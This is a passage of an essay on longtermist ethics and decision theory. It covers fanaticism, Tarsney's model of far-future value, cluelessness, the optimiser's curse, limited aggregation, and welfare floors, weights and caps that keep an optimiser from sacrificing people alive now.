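Someone who prefers a ceiling on value but is unsure about it may still end up a fanatic. Suppose she gives 99% weight to the bounded curve and 1% to the view that value is simply *T*/40, and averages the two. A small extension of life has almost the same value on both views. If she used only the bounded curve, she would never give up a guaranteed 40 years for a one-in-a-million chance of a longer life. Using the average, she would do so if the longer life lasted more than about 2.5 billion years.

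Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this for people who treat ethical uncertainty the way expected utility theory treats other uncertainty. If any theory they take seriously has no ceiling, their overall preferences have none either. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues for a similar conclusion in the post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*. One way to avoid this conclusion is to act on whichever theory seems most likely, but a change from 49% to 51% confidence could then reverse a person's choices. The dispute is still open, and Birnbaum (2025) argues the other side in *Against being fanatical*, starting from a formal account of how people build ethical theories.

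### One chance in 100,000

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to strong longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute summary of their paper gives the example of spending $1 billion on AI safety for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the money could almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill reply that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for the objection to apply.

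The second reply is stronger than it may seem. At $4,000 per life, $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000 people. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it saves 80,000 lives in expectation, even without counting future generations. That is fewer than the bednets would save, but not absurdly fewer. People often make sacrifices to avoid unlikely harms. Russell's example is a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday to avoid a small chance of giving her grandfather COVID-19.

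Splitting the spending into small donations does not make it more fanatical. If a million donors give $1,000 each, each has roughly a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference. Under a rule that ignored such chances, all of them should keep their money, but a government could spend the same $1 billion. According to a Global Priorities Institute summary of another of her papers, Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat longtermism.

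But the reply covers only the chance of preventing the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates also depend on unlikely futures. If humanity has a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way, the $1 billion has about a one in a billion chance of both preventing a catastrophe and leading to a settled galaxy. For the asteroid search, even the chance of saving humanity is only 1 in 300 billion.

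Even their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, could come from either a million more years on Earth or a 0.1% chance of a billion years. Suppose an optimiser ignores any chance below one in a million. If the million years are nearly certain once humanity avoids the catastrophe, the $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of securing them, and the optimiser counts all 10¹⁴ lives. If the lives instead depend on the 0.1% chance, the combined probability is 1 in 100 million, and the optimiser counts none.

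## Whether the effects of present acts last

Preventing a catastrophe secures a billion years only if humanity then survives that long. Other good acts similarly benefit the distant future only if their effects last, and the effects of most of them fade much sooner.

If an act's benefit starts at *b* per year and halves every ten years, its total value is *b* × 10/ln 2, or about 14.4*b*, even if the future is endless. If the benefit never faded, a billion years of it would be worth a billion *b*. A fading benefit would need a half-life of about 690 million years to reach the same total.

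### Conditions for a lasting difference

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers acts meant to put the world into a better state and keep it there. The better state has to be much better than the alternative, and the act has to make it noticeably more likely. The better state also has to last once reached, and the worse state would have to last if nobody acted.

It is easy to overlook that other people might have made the same change later. Suppose campaigners win a reform that will last 500 years on average before somebody repeals it. If others would have won the same reform after 20 years on average, and the chances of repeal and of others winning it stay constant from year to year, the campaigners make a difference for an average of only 1/(1/500 + 1/20), or about 19 years. Making the reform impossible to repeal would add only about one year.

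Extinction is unusually likely to have lasting effects, because another intelligent species would have to evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere to take humanity's place. Tarsney thinks good institutions and values might last too, with the right constitution or traditions to protect them, but people may not know which ones can last or how to protect them. Lasting is also not enough, since a metal object buried deep underground may stay there for a million years without mattering to anybody.

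An act can have a lasting effect on average even if no particular state of the world lasts. Tarsney imagines a society whose values get better or worse by one step at a time, with equal probability. An act that moves them up a step leaves them one step higher in expectation at every later date, although the random changes soon make the improvement hard to detect. The improvement would fade only if something tended to return values to their usual level.

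In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that no one choosing rationally would rely on forecasts beyond a few centuries. In Philip Tetlock's research, experts forecasting political events five years ahead did little better than chance, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that looks more than a century ahead. He thinks lack of knowledge limits people's ability to improve the far future more than lack of power does. For example, someone who knew the chances of every outcome could write instructions for world leaders and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them.

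### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life in the near term. Research on preventing catastrophes would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years.

He counts the value of the research only after those 1,000 years, and only until the first event that makes it irrelevant. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway, or the appearance of another civilisation that would have replaced humanity. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the research is worth

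*p* × ∫ [*E* + *S* × *n*(*t*)] × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *p* is the increase in the chance of survival, *E* is the value per year on Earth, *S* is the value per year around each settled star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by year *t*. The factor e^(−*rt*) is the chance that no such event has happened by year *t*.

| Quantity | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of survival, *p* | 2 in 10¹⁴ |
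| Value on Earth, *E* | 6 billion healthy life-years a year |
| Value around each settled star, *S* | 300 million healthy life-years a year |
| Start of settlement | 1,000 years from now |
| Speed of settlement | a tenth of the speed of light |
| End of the future | 10¹⁴ years, or 500 million if people stay on Earth |

To estimate *p*, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point by working on nothing else for 1,000 years. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work available, so if each hour contributes equally, it would raise the chance of survival by at least 2 in 10¹⁴.

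Tarsney considers this figure almost certainly far too low, but it is about seven times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what $1 million spent on the asteroid search would achieve. Their estimate for AI safety is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. These comparisons are rough because both of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates cover only this century.

The next table shows the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

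| Yearly rate of events that end the difference | If people settle space | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle space, cutting the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes the research 10,000 times as valuable. The difference the research makes lasts ten times as long on average, and settlers can reach a thousand times as many stars in ten times as many years.

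If people settle beyond Earth, the research does more good than the health programmes as long as the rate is below 0.0135% a year, which means an average wait of more than about 7,400 years for the first such event. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower than that, though he doesn't consider it obvious. If people stay on Earth, the average wait has to be more than about 83 million years. He finds this extremely demanding, partly because another intelligent species might well evolve sooner.

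More generous assumptions make the second limit much easier to meet. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and life on Earth were eventually worth 100 times as much per year as now, the research would be the better choice at any rate below about 0.6% a year. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety gives the same limit without any growth in value, provided the gain lasts through the first 1,000 years. So even for people who expect humanity to stay on Earth, the comparison depends heavily on how much $1 million can raise the chance of survival, and the evidence on that is weak.

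The research can also be the better choice without a future of billions of years. If people settle space and the rate is 1 in 100,000 a year, 99% of the research's value comes within about a million years.

### Reliance on very large futures

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the model and its inputs. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper gives an example with three probabilities:

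- at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle space as the model assumes
- if they do, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million a year or less
- if they do, at least a 1 in a million chance that the average star supports 10²⁵ people at a time

The research is then worth over 100 billion times as much as the health programmes. Nearly all of that value comes from a case with a combined probability of about one in a trillion. $1 million raises the chance of survival by only 2 in 10¹⁴, so it has about a 2 in 10²⁶ chance of securing that enormous future. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has good reason to ignore this case.

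But the research can be worth more than the health programmes even without it. With 300 million people per star, the first two probabilities alone make the research worth about 47 times as much. If each of those two were 10%, it would be worth about 470,000 times as much. The only very small probability left would then be *p*, which grows with the amount spent.

The weights are partly a matter of judgement. According to a note in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, one reviewer suggested that the combination of the largest populations with very fast settlement might have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make its contribution to the sum negligible. Tarsney calls that overconfident but admits that the evidence is inconclusive. He considers cases like this one borderline under his own theory of when people may ignore small probabilities.

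### How many choices have large far effects

Tarsney's example is an act aimed at human survival, and few decisions have that aim. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how often the best option has expected long-term benefits larger than the expected short-term effects of any option. He thinks this is rare, partly because large lasting effects are usually very unlikely. He illustrates this with an act whose long-term effects follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance that it saves more than 50 lives is less than one in a million, and effects larger than that add almost nothing to its expected value.

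His evidence comes from research on how long historical events affect the places where they happened. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas.

Comparing areas in this way can miss effects that spread across a whole country. Thorstad notes that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki ended a major war. Some effects seem to have lasted for centuries. The African slave trade may have permanently reduced trust in the regions it hit hardest, and the plough may have widened the division of labour between men and women. Thorstad replies that many of these findings are controversial, that such cases are rare, and that most of these events mattered about as much at the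 time as they did later.

He also argues that possible good and bad effects often largely cancel out. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into the founder's chief opponent. It is hard to say whether Rome's sacking of Carthage made the modern world better or worse. Someone who knows nothing about an act's long-term value should treat gains and losses as equally likely, and should not move far from that view on weak evidence. Overall value is also harder to predict than any single measure. Bednets, for example, affect population, economic growth and public services as well as malaria deaths.

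People can also choose only among options they know about. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would change history for the better. But a donor with $5,000 doesn't know who they are and is choosing among about half a dozen charities. If one option in 1,000 had such large benefits, a set of six would include one only 0.6% of the time.

Longtermists can accept much of this, because a donor who can support any cause needs to find only one such option. Thorstad grants that there may have been one in the 1990s, when the United States Congress was deciding whether to fund the Space Guard Survey. For $70 million, the survey has mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. His three objections have little force here, because extinction is permanent and tracking asteroids is unlikely to cause an impact.

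However, Thorstad's cost estimate of about $7 per expected future life seems to contain a mistake. He assumes 10¹³ future lives, a 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact within a century and a one in a million chance that an impact causes extinction. These inputs actually give about $42,000, even if warning always prevents extinction. The lower figure seems to leave out the chance of an impact. The survey is therefore as cost-effective as bednets, at $4,000 a life, only if humanity can expect about 10¹⁴ future lives. Many estimates are far higher, but the example depends more on the size of the future than Thorstad's figure suggests.

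### Effects of unknown sign

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman described a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems clearly right, but one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary acts change who is born, so they could have equally large consequences that nobody can foresee, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*.

Hilary Greaves later distinguished two kinds of cluelessness. In *simple cluelessness*, as when choosing which day to go shopping, there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects to favour one option over another. In *complex cluelessness*, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria might increase the population at first, lower birth rates later, speed up economic growth and add to pollution. The reasons to expect good effects and the reasons to expect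 bad ones are not symmetrical, so the effects may not cancel out.

This matters in the earlier choice between saving 1,000 people and taking an option that could gain or lose a billion expected lives. That option loses 20 million lives in expectation if *q*, the probability of a gain, is 49%, and gains 20 million if *q* is 51%.

Thorstad points out that gains and losses can largely cancel even if they are not equally likely. When *q* is 51%, 98% of the billion lives cancel, but the remaining 2% is 20 million lives, which is still 20,000 times the 1,000 people.

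Someone who can say only that *q* is between 49% and 51% has no single expected value to compare with the 1,000 lives, and might conclude that either choice is permissible. An optimiser needs one number for each option, so it has to guess a value for *q*. It will abandon the 1,000 people if it guesses 50.1% and save them if it guesses 49.9%.

Greaves and MacAskill do not think cluelessness defeats their argument. According to the Global Priorities Institute, they examine versions of the objection based on simple cluelessness, possibilities nobody has thought of, arbitrary probabilities, ranges of probabilities and dislike of unknown odds. They also point out that a donor who doesn't know which projects will work can fund research to find out or invest the money for later.

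Money invested for the distant future may also be lost. The Global Priorities Institute notes that $1 growing at 5% a year would become $17,000 in 200 years. But if the fund had a 2% chance each year of losing everything through war, theft or a change in the law, the expected amount would be about $300.

### The optimiser's curse

Estimates whose errors cancel on average can still mislead someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate, because a high estimate is more likely than a low one to contain an error in the option's favour. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and showed that the resulting disappointment may be substantial. Researchers in finance and management had noticed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and two of them called it "postdecision surprise".

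Suppose a ministry evaluates ten programmes that would each save 100 lives. Its estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 131, so if the ministry chooses that programme, it should expect to save about 31 fewer lives than estimated. With 100 programmes, the average shortfall would be about 50. The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in a 2007 correction that fixed an error in their original simulation.

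The effect is worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose the ministry adds ten speculative programmes that would also save 100 lives each, but the estimates for these have a standard deviation of 1,000. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1,640, and the ministry will choose a speculative programme 99.9% of the time, although it would save no more lives than the others. Benefits in the far future are especially hard to estimate, so a decision-maker who relies on unadjusted estimates will tend to favour programmes with such benefits even when the benefits are no larger.

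Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with a *prior*, the range of values one would expect before seeing the estimate. They call this "disciplined skepticism". A paper written a year after theirs offered a similar solution but attracted only three citations in 20 years. One of its authors wrote a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*.

If the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of *τ*, and the estimate has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of *σ*, then

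corrected value = estimate × *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)

Suppose *τ* is 1,000 lives. An estimate of 1,000 lives with an error of 300 shrinks to 1,000 × 1,000,000/1,090,000, or about 917. An estimate of a million lives with an error of a million shrinks to about 1, so the option with the larger original estimate now ranks lower.

When the error is always as large as the estimate, larger estimates have smaller adjusted values past a certain point. With this prior, an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 500, the highest adjusted value possible. An estimate of 10,000 shrinks to about 99, and one of 100,000 to about 10.

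Thorstad uses the same formula to explain why long-term forecasts deserve less trust. If the error in a forecast grows by 10 lives for each year into the future, then with the same prior, a forecast for 100 years from now keeps half its value, one for 1,000 years keeps about 1%, and one for 10,000 years keeps about 0.01%. The correction works like a discount rate, although it gives later people's welfare the same weight as anyone else's.

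### Thin and heavy tails

The correction from a million lives to 1 depends heavily on the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are extraordinarily unlikely. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the chance that any given option really saves a million lives is about 1 in 10^217,000. Someone who starts with this prior has almost ruled out such an option before seeing the evidence, so she will attribute nearly all of a very uncertain estimate of a million to error. This prior is hard to justify when a few past efforts, such as the eradication of smallpox, have saved many millions of lives.

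A prior with heavier tails can give a very different answer. Suppose 99% of options come from the distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the other 1% come from one with a standard deviation of a million. The estimate of a million, with the same error, then shrinks to about 4,500 instead of 1. The estimate of 1,000 still shrinks to about 917, so the speculative option is better again. It remains better as long as more than about 0.2% of options come from the wider distribution.

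With heavier tails, the correction still cuts the estimate of a million by more than 99%. But if the tails are heavier, the optimiser's curse alone cannot show that far-future benefits are small. Thorstad says he does not think a normal distribution is always the right model for those benefits.

The share of options with very large effects would be hard to measure. Researchers would have to examine about 1,500 randomly chosen past acts, and find none with effects that large, to be 95% confident that the share is below 0.2%. Studies of wars, the slave trade and the plough are far from a random sample, and they can measure only the effects that have appeared so far.

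## Protecting people alive now within the objective

Correcting uncertain estimates can reduce how much the far future outweighs the present. But if the far future still outweighs the present at all, an optimiser that adds up all welfare will sacrifice people alive now. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add up welfare this way, because a great many small benefits should not outweigh one person's life.

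### Limited aggregation

In a 1998 book, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has another hour to run. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching.

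If welfare simply adds up, a large enough audience justifies making Jones wait. For example, if an immediate rescue spares him 10,000 units of suffering and the interruption reduces each viewer's welfare by a hundredth of a unit, he should wait if more than a million people are watching the match.

A rule against ever adding up claims would help Jones but give odd results elsewhere. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, observes that many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. *Limited aggregation* tries to fit both judgements. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out Voorhoeve's version in five steps:

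1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The right option satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

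*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives two common reasons for limiting aggregation. Nobody experiences the sum of a million small annoyances, so nobody has a complaint as large as that sum. It may also be disrespectful to someone facing death to weigh her life against such annoyances.

An optimiser can't use Voorhoeve's rule as its objective, because the rule can rank options in a circle and no set of scores can reproduce that ranking. Suppose losing a finger is relevant to losing a leg, and losing a leg is relevant to dying, but losing a finger is not relevant to dying. Saving a million fingers can then beat saving 1,000 legs, which can beat saving one life, but saving one life beats saving a million fingers.

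Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". On some versions, a losing group can overtake a winning one even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. On others, two groups that lose separately can win when combined against the two groups that beat them. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart defends limited aggregation against Horton's argument.

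### Future people's claims

Voorhoeve's steps do not depend on when people live. If a ministry can either save 1,000 people now or save a million people in 500 years with certainty, limited aggregation requires it to save the million, because each of them has as much to lose as anyone alive today.

Limited aggregation does protect people alive now from being outweighed by benefits that are small for each recipient. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) imagines that Lisa has $1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. Under limited aggregation, she should save the life.

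Heikkinen suggests that preventing extinction may resemble Lisa's foundation. He thinks coming into existence may benefit a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty would. This is doubtful, because if existence benefits her at all, the benefit is her whole life, including every good thing in it. People who deny that existence is a benefit have a better reason to think her claim to exist is weak.

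A different argument grants that future people have full claims, but points out that most present acts change each person's chances only minutely.

### Prospects and outcomes

*Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) adapts a case from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Bernard has a fatal disease and will almost certainly die unless he gets all five doses of a medicine. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them, and nobody knows which, will develop the disease unless each takes one dose.

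Judging claims by *prospects* (*ex ante*) means asking how much an option improves a particular person's chances. The medicine takes Bernard from almost certain death to almost certain survival, while each of the others gains only 20 percentage points, so his claim is much stronger. Judging claims by *outcomes* (*ex post*) means counting the people who would die, even if nobody can name them yet. One person would die either way, so the claims are equal.

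Heikkinen favours prospects, for a reason he takes from the philosopher Johann Frick. In the example, a million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine would fail 1% of them at random. Another would save everyone except 10,000 children, already known to doctors, whose genes make it lethal to them. Either way 10,000 children die, but most people would choose the vaccine that gives every child a 99% chance of surviving.

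Curran applies both approaches to a donor called Arthur, who can either pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country, so it saves 50 lives in expectation.

Judged by each person's prospects, the patients have by far the strongest claims, because the research improves each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million. To test whether such small claims are relevant, Curran asks what a person could refuse to do for someone else. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across the road, and crossing would expose him to a tiny risk of being killed by a car. Harry ought to cross anyway, and Curran concludes that claims to avoid a tiny risk of death are irrelevant when someone else faces a large one.

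But testing one person at a time may overlook the total number of deaths. If 100 million people each took an independent one in two million risk to save ten patients, about 50 of them would die. Each might have a duty to take the risk if she were the only one, but it is much less clear that all of them should.

Curran accepts that judging by outcomes favours the research, since 50 deaths outnumber ten, but only if each citizen's risk is independent. The catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so the research would not save 50 people in any outcome. It would instead make each of 100 million possible deaths less likely by one in two million. She discounts each claim accordingly and again finds it too weak to be relevant. If Arthur treats the patients, he can be almost certain that nobody else will die as a result.

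This conclusion depends on discounting the claims before deciding whether they are relevant. A death from AI is relevant to a death from illness, so if Arthur decided relevance first, he could add up the 100 million claims and then multiply by the probability. Curran replies that this order would forbid a flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because the inhabitant's possible death would make the passengers' saved time irrelevant, however unlikely a crash was. Her reply is compatible with a mixed rule, under which deaths are always relevant to other deaths and discounting comes first only when the harms differ in kind. The mixed rule would permit both the flights and the research, but anyone defending it would have to explain why the two comparisons should be treated differently.

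Heikkinen applies the same reasoning to a donor who can give cash to about a thousand very poor households or fund AI research with a tiny chance of helping vast numbers of future people. He thinks the most plausible limits on aggregation support giving the cash. But he follows Frick in treating individual claims as only part of what makes an act right, because otherwise one known person would take priority over any number of unknown ones. He therefore assumes the research has a higher, but not overwhelmingly higher, expected value. Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates contradict that assumption, so this version may not protect people alive now in the most extreme cases.

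### Volcanoes and bednets

The reasoning that protects Arthur's patients also counts against ordinary disaster planning. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city's 10 million people. A government can either make the city safe, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, or save one patient, Donald. The argument about Arthur favours saving Donald, which Curran agrees would be hard to accept.

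Curran responds by judging whole programmes of disaster prevention by their outcomes. One project will probably save nobody, but a government that runs many can expect to save someone eventually. 5,000 independent projects like this one would have about a 92% chance of preventing at least one deadly eruption. She thinks nobody can reasonably expect the same of work on far-future catastrophes.

That is right if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1%, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, because even removing the whole risk would probably save nobody. But a programme that covered many dangers over many centuries would have a much better chance of saving someone. The rule of ignoring small probabilities had the same problem, because its results also depended on how many acts one groups together.

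Judging by prospects can even be worse for most people alive now. If protecting one person with a bednet costs $4, and bednets save one life for every $4,000, each protected person's risk of death falls by one in 1,000. Under a rule that always meets the strongest single claim, the government would spend its $1.2 billion on one dying patient, if her treatment cost that much, and let 300,000 people die of malaria. Limited aggregation can avoid this by counting a risk of one in 1,000 as relevant, but it then needs a cutoff between that and Arthur's one in two million.

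### Side constraints

A *side constraint* forbids certain ways of treating people even when doing so would lead to the best outcome. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five others. An optimiser can respect a side constraint by deleting the forbidden options and ranking the rest. A constraint against killing rules out killing people now for the sake of the future, but it may still allow a plan that lets them die by spending nothing on their health.

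In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill argued that side constraints lose their force when enough is at stake. Heikkinen finds this somewhat plausible, since it seems right to lie to a murderer if the lie saves ten people. But if the future contains 10²⁴ lives, almost any constraint is overridden. If it is permissible to kill one person to save a million, it would also be permissible to kill someone to raise humanity's chance of securing that future by one in 10¹⁸.

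Heikkinen objects that huge stakes can consist entirely of trivial claims. Preventing every broken nail in history would not justify leaving someone to die. His objection does not apply if the future claims are to life itself and the act is likely to succeed. If success is very unlikely, whether it applies depends on the earlier dispute about prospects and outcomes.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can have a duty to do something even when it benefits each recipient only a tiny amount. Their examples include voting, fighting in the Second World War and cutting one's carbon emissions. Heikkinen answers that small claims matter when nothing much more serious competes with them. A citizen may have a duty to vote, but not if she would have to leave someone to die on the way.

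Side constraints also need a rule about risk. Every car journey might kill somebody, so a constraint against any chance of killing would forbid driving.

### Three plans

To protect people alive now from neglect as well as attack, a designer can build that protection into the objective. In this example, an optimiser has three plans, each with a near-term score and a far-future score.

| Objective | Plan 1 (100 near, 0 far) | Plan 2 (90 near, 1,000,000 far) | Plan 3 (0 near, 1,100,000 far) | Choice |
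|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 100 | 1,000,090 | 1,100,000 | Plan 3 |
| Near-term floor of 80 | 100 | 1,000,090 | Excluded | Plan 2 |
| Near-term score × 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,900,000 | 1,100,000 | Plan 2 |
| Far score capped at 20 | 100 | 110 | 20 | Plan 2 |

Maximizing the plain sum leaves nothing for people alive now in order to raise the far score by 100,000 units, or 10%. The floor, the weight and the cap each give up that gain, but their results differ when the numbers change.

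### Welfare floors

A *welfare floor* is a minimum of near-term welfare that an optimiser must secure before it maximises anything else. A floor of 80 excludes plan 3, however high its far score. But under Chichilnisky's criterion, a large enough permanent gain can still outweigh a loss of near-term welfare.

The floor gives no special protection to welfare above 80. If another plan scored 80 for the near term and 1,000,011 for the far future, the optimiser would choose it over plan 2, taking 10 units from people alive now to add 11 to the far future. With many plans to choose from, near-term welfare will tend to fall to the floor.

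Below the floor, the optimiser will not trade any present welfare for future gains. It would reject a plan that scored 79, just under the floor, in the near term and a billion in the far future, even if losing that one extra unit now were the only way to save humanity.

The level is also partly arbitrary, since nothing special happens between 79 and 80. Defenders can answer that speed limits and poverty lines are arbitrary in the same way and still useful. The exact level does not matter in the example, because any floor above 0 and up to 90 leads to plan 2, but it matters more when the plans are closer together.

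After a disaster, every plan may fall below the floor. An optimiser could then pick the plan closest to the floor, but it would choose a plan with 70 near and 0 far over one with 69 near and a million far. A softer rule subtracts a penalty for each unit below the floor. With a penalty of 10,000 per unit, the optimiser chooses the plan with 69 near. It also accepts the plan with 79 near and a billion far, and still rejects plan 3, whose total falls to 300,000. But plan 3 would win again if its far score were above about 1.8 million, so the penalty limits sacrifices only if the far scores are not too large.

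A floor on *expected* near-term welfare allows large gambles. If everyone's survival is worth 100 and everyone's death is worth 0, a floor of 80 permits a 20% chance of killing everybody. As in Bostrom's model, it also permits the certain death of a fifth of the population. A designer could instead require welfare of at least 80 with 99.9% probability and set a separate floor for each person.

### The shadow price of a floor

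The *shadow price* of a floor is the extra far value an optimiser could get if the floor were one unit lower. When the optimiser must choose one of the three plans, lowering the floor from 80 to 79 changes nothing, so the shadow price is zero.

The trade-off is more informative if the optimiser can choose between plans at random. It could then meet the floor of 80 on average by choosing plan 2 with probability 8/9 and plan 3 with probability 1/9, for an expected far score of about 1,011,111. Lowering the floor by one unit would allow slightly more of plan 3 and raise the expected far score by 100,000/90, or about 1,111. If the floor were above 90, the optimiser would have to mix plans 1 and 2, and raising the floor by one unit would reduce the expected far score by 100,000. A designer who sees these figures can decide whether each of the last 10 units of protection is worth 90 times as much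 as each of the others.

The same idea works for a long series of decisions. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a requirement such as a floor. In this case, each action earns a near-term reward and a far reward, and the program looks for the policy with the highest expected far reward among those that meet the near-term floor. One method finds the shadow price by trial and error:

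1. Set the price of near-term reward to zero.
2. Find the policy that maximises far reward plus the price times near-term reward.
3. Raise the price if that policy falls short of the floor, or lower it (but not below zero) if the policy exceeds the floor.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the program chooses among the three plans and changes the price by 10 for each unit of shortfall or excess. At a price of zero, it chooses plan 3, which falls 80 units short of the floor, so the price rises to 800. It chooses plan 3 again, and the price rises to 1,600. It then chooses plan 2, which exceeds the floor by 10 units, so the price falls by 100 each round until it reaches 1,100 and the program returns to plan 3. After that, the program repeats a cycle of eight rounds of plan 2 and one of plan 3, which matches the probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. Smaller steps would keep the price close to 1,111.

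Linear programming can solve the problem more directly. The unknowns are how often the program takes each action in each state, and the floor is one more linear constraint. The solution gives both the best policy and the shadow price.

Either way, the program may meet the floor only on average. A policy that follows plan 3 one time in nine leaves people alive now with nothing on those occasions. If the near-term score has to reach 80 every time, the designer must forbid mixing plans in this way.

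### Fixed weights

Multiplying near-term welfare by a fixed weight avoids jumps, never leaves the optimiser without a plan, and protects near-term welfare at every level. In the example, plan 2 beats plan 3 if the weight is above 1,111, and beats plan 1 if it is below 100,000. These limits equal the two shadow prices, because the weight and the shadow price both measure how many far units one near-term unit is worth.

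A suitable weight depends on the size of the far scores. With a weight of 10,000, the optimiser chooses plan 3 if all the far scores are multiplied by 1,000, and plan 1 if they are divided by 1,000. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the number of future lives run from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁴, so a weight that suits one end of the range could be wrong by a factor of 10 billion at the other. With the floor of 80, the optimiser chooses plan 2 in all these cases, because the floor's shadow price changes with the far scores.

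A designer could fix this by rescaling each score so that the worst available plan gets 0 and the best gets 1. If near-term welfare then counts for 60% and the far future for 40%, plan 2 gets a total of 0.90, plan 1 gets 0.60 and plan 3 gets 0.40, whatever units the far-future scores were in.

However, rescaling makes the choice depend on plans the optimiser rejects. Suppose we add a fourth plan with a near score of 0 and a far score of 100 million. Its rescaled total is 0.40, so it loses to plan 1. But plan 2's far score is now 1% of the best available, which cuts plan 2's total to 0.54, so the optimiser switches from plan 2 to plan 1.

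A weight of 10,000 is also hard to justify morally, since it treats equal benefits to present and future people very unequally. Its defenders might appeal to special relationships, but Parfit's objections to discounting for kinship would apply too. They could also say the weight is only a practical way to allow for unreliable estimates of far-future benefits, but then it should change as the evidence improves.

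### Caps on far-future value

A cap limits how much the far future can add to an option's score. Suppose the far future can add between 0 and 20 points, and the best plan for people alive now scores 100 on near-term welfare. The optimiser will then never choose a plan that scores below 80 for them. If a disaster reduced the best available score to 70, this minimum would fall to 50. At least one plan will always meet the minimum, because it is set relative to the best score available.

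This cap can also rule out saving the future at a small loss to present people. It ranks plan 1, with a total of 100, above a plan with 79 near and a billion far, whose total is 99. Defenders can reply that duties to help others have limits, and that a cap sets how much present people must give up. But this defence is weak if giving up slightly more would save humanity.

Raising the cap makes such a rescue possible but weakens the protection. With a cap of 500,000, the optimiser still chooses plan 2 in the example. If plan 2 offered only 400,000 far units, the optimiser would choose plan 3 and leave people alive now with nothing.

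A hard cap also treats all far scores above it as equal. With a cap of 20, a plan with a million far units ranks the same as a plan with 20 if their near-term scores are the same. A smooth curve, like the bounded curve for length of life, avoids this. If a far score of *F* adds 20 × (1 − exp(−*F*/1,000,000)), a higher far score is always better but never adds more than 20. Plan 2 then gets about 102.6, compared with 100 for plan 1 and 13.3 for plan 3.

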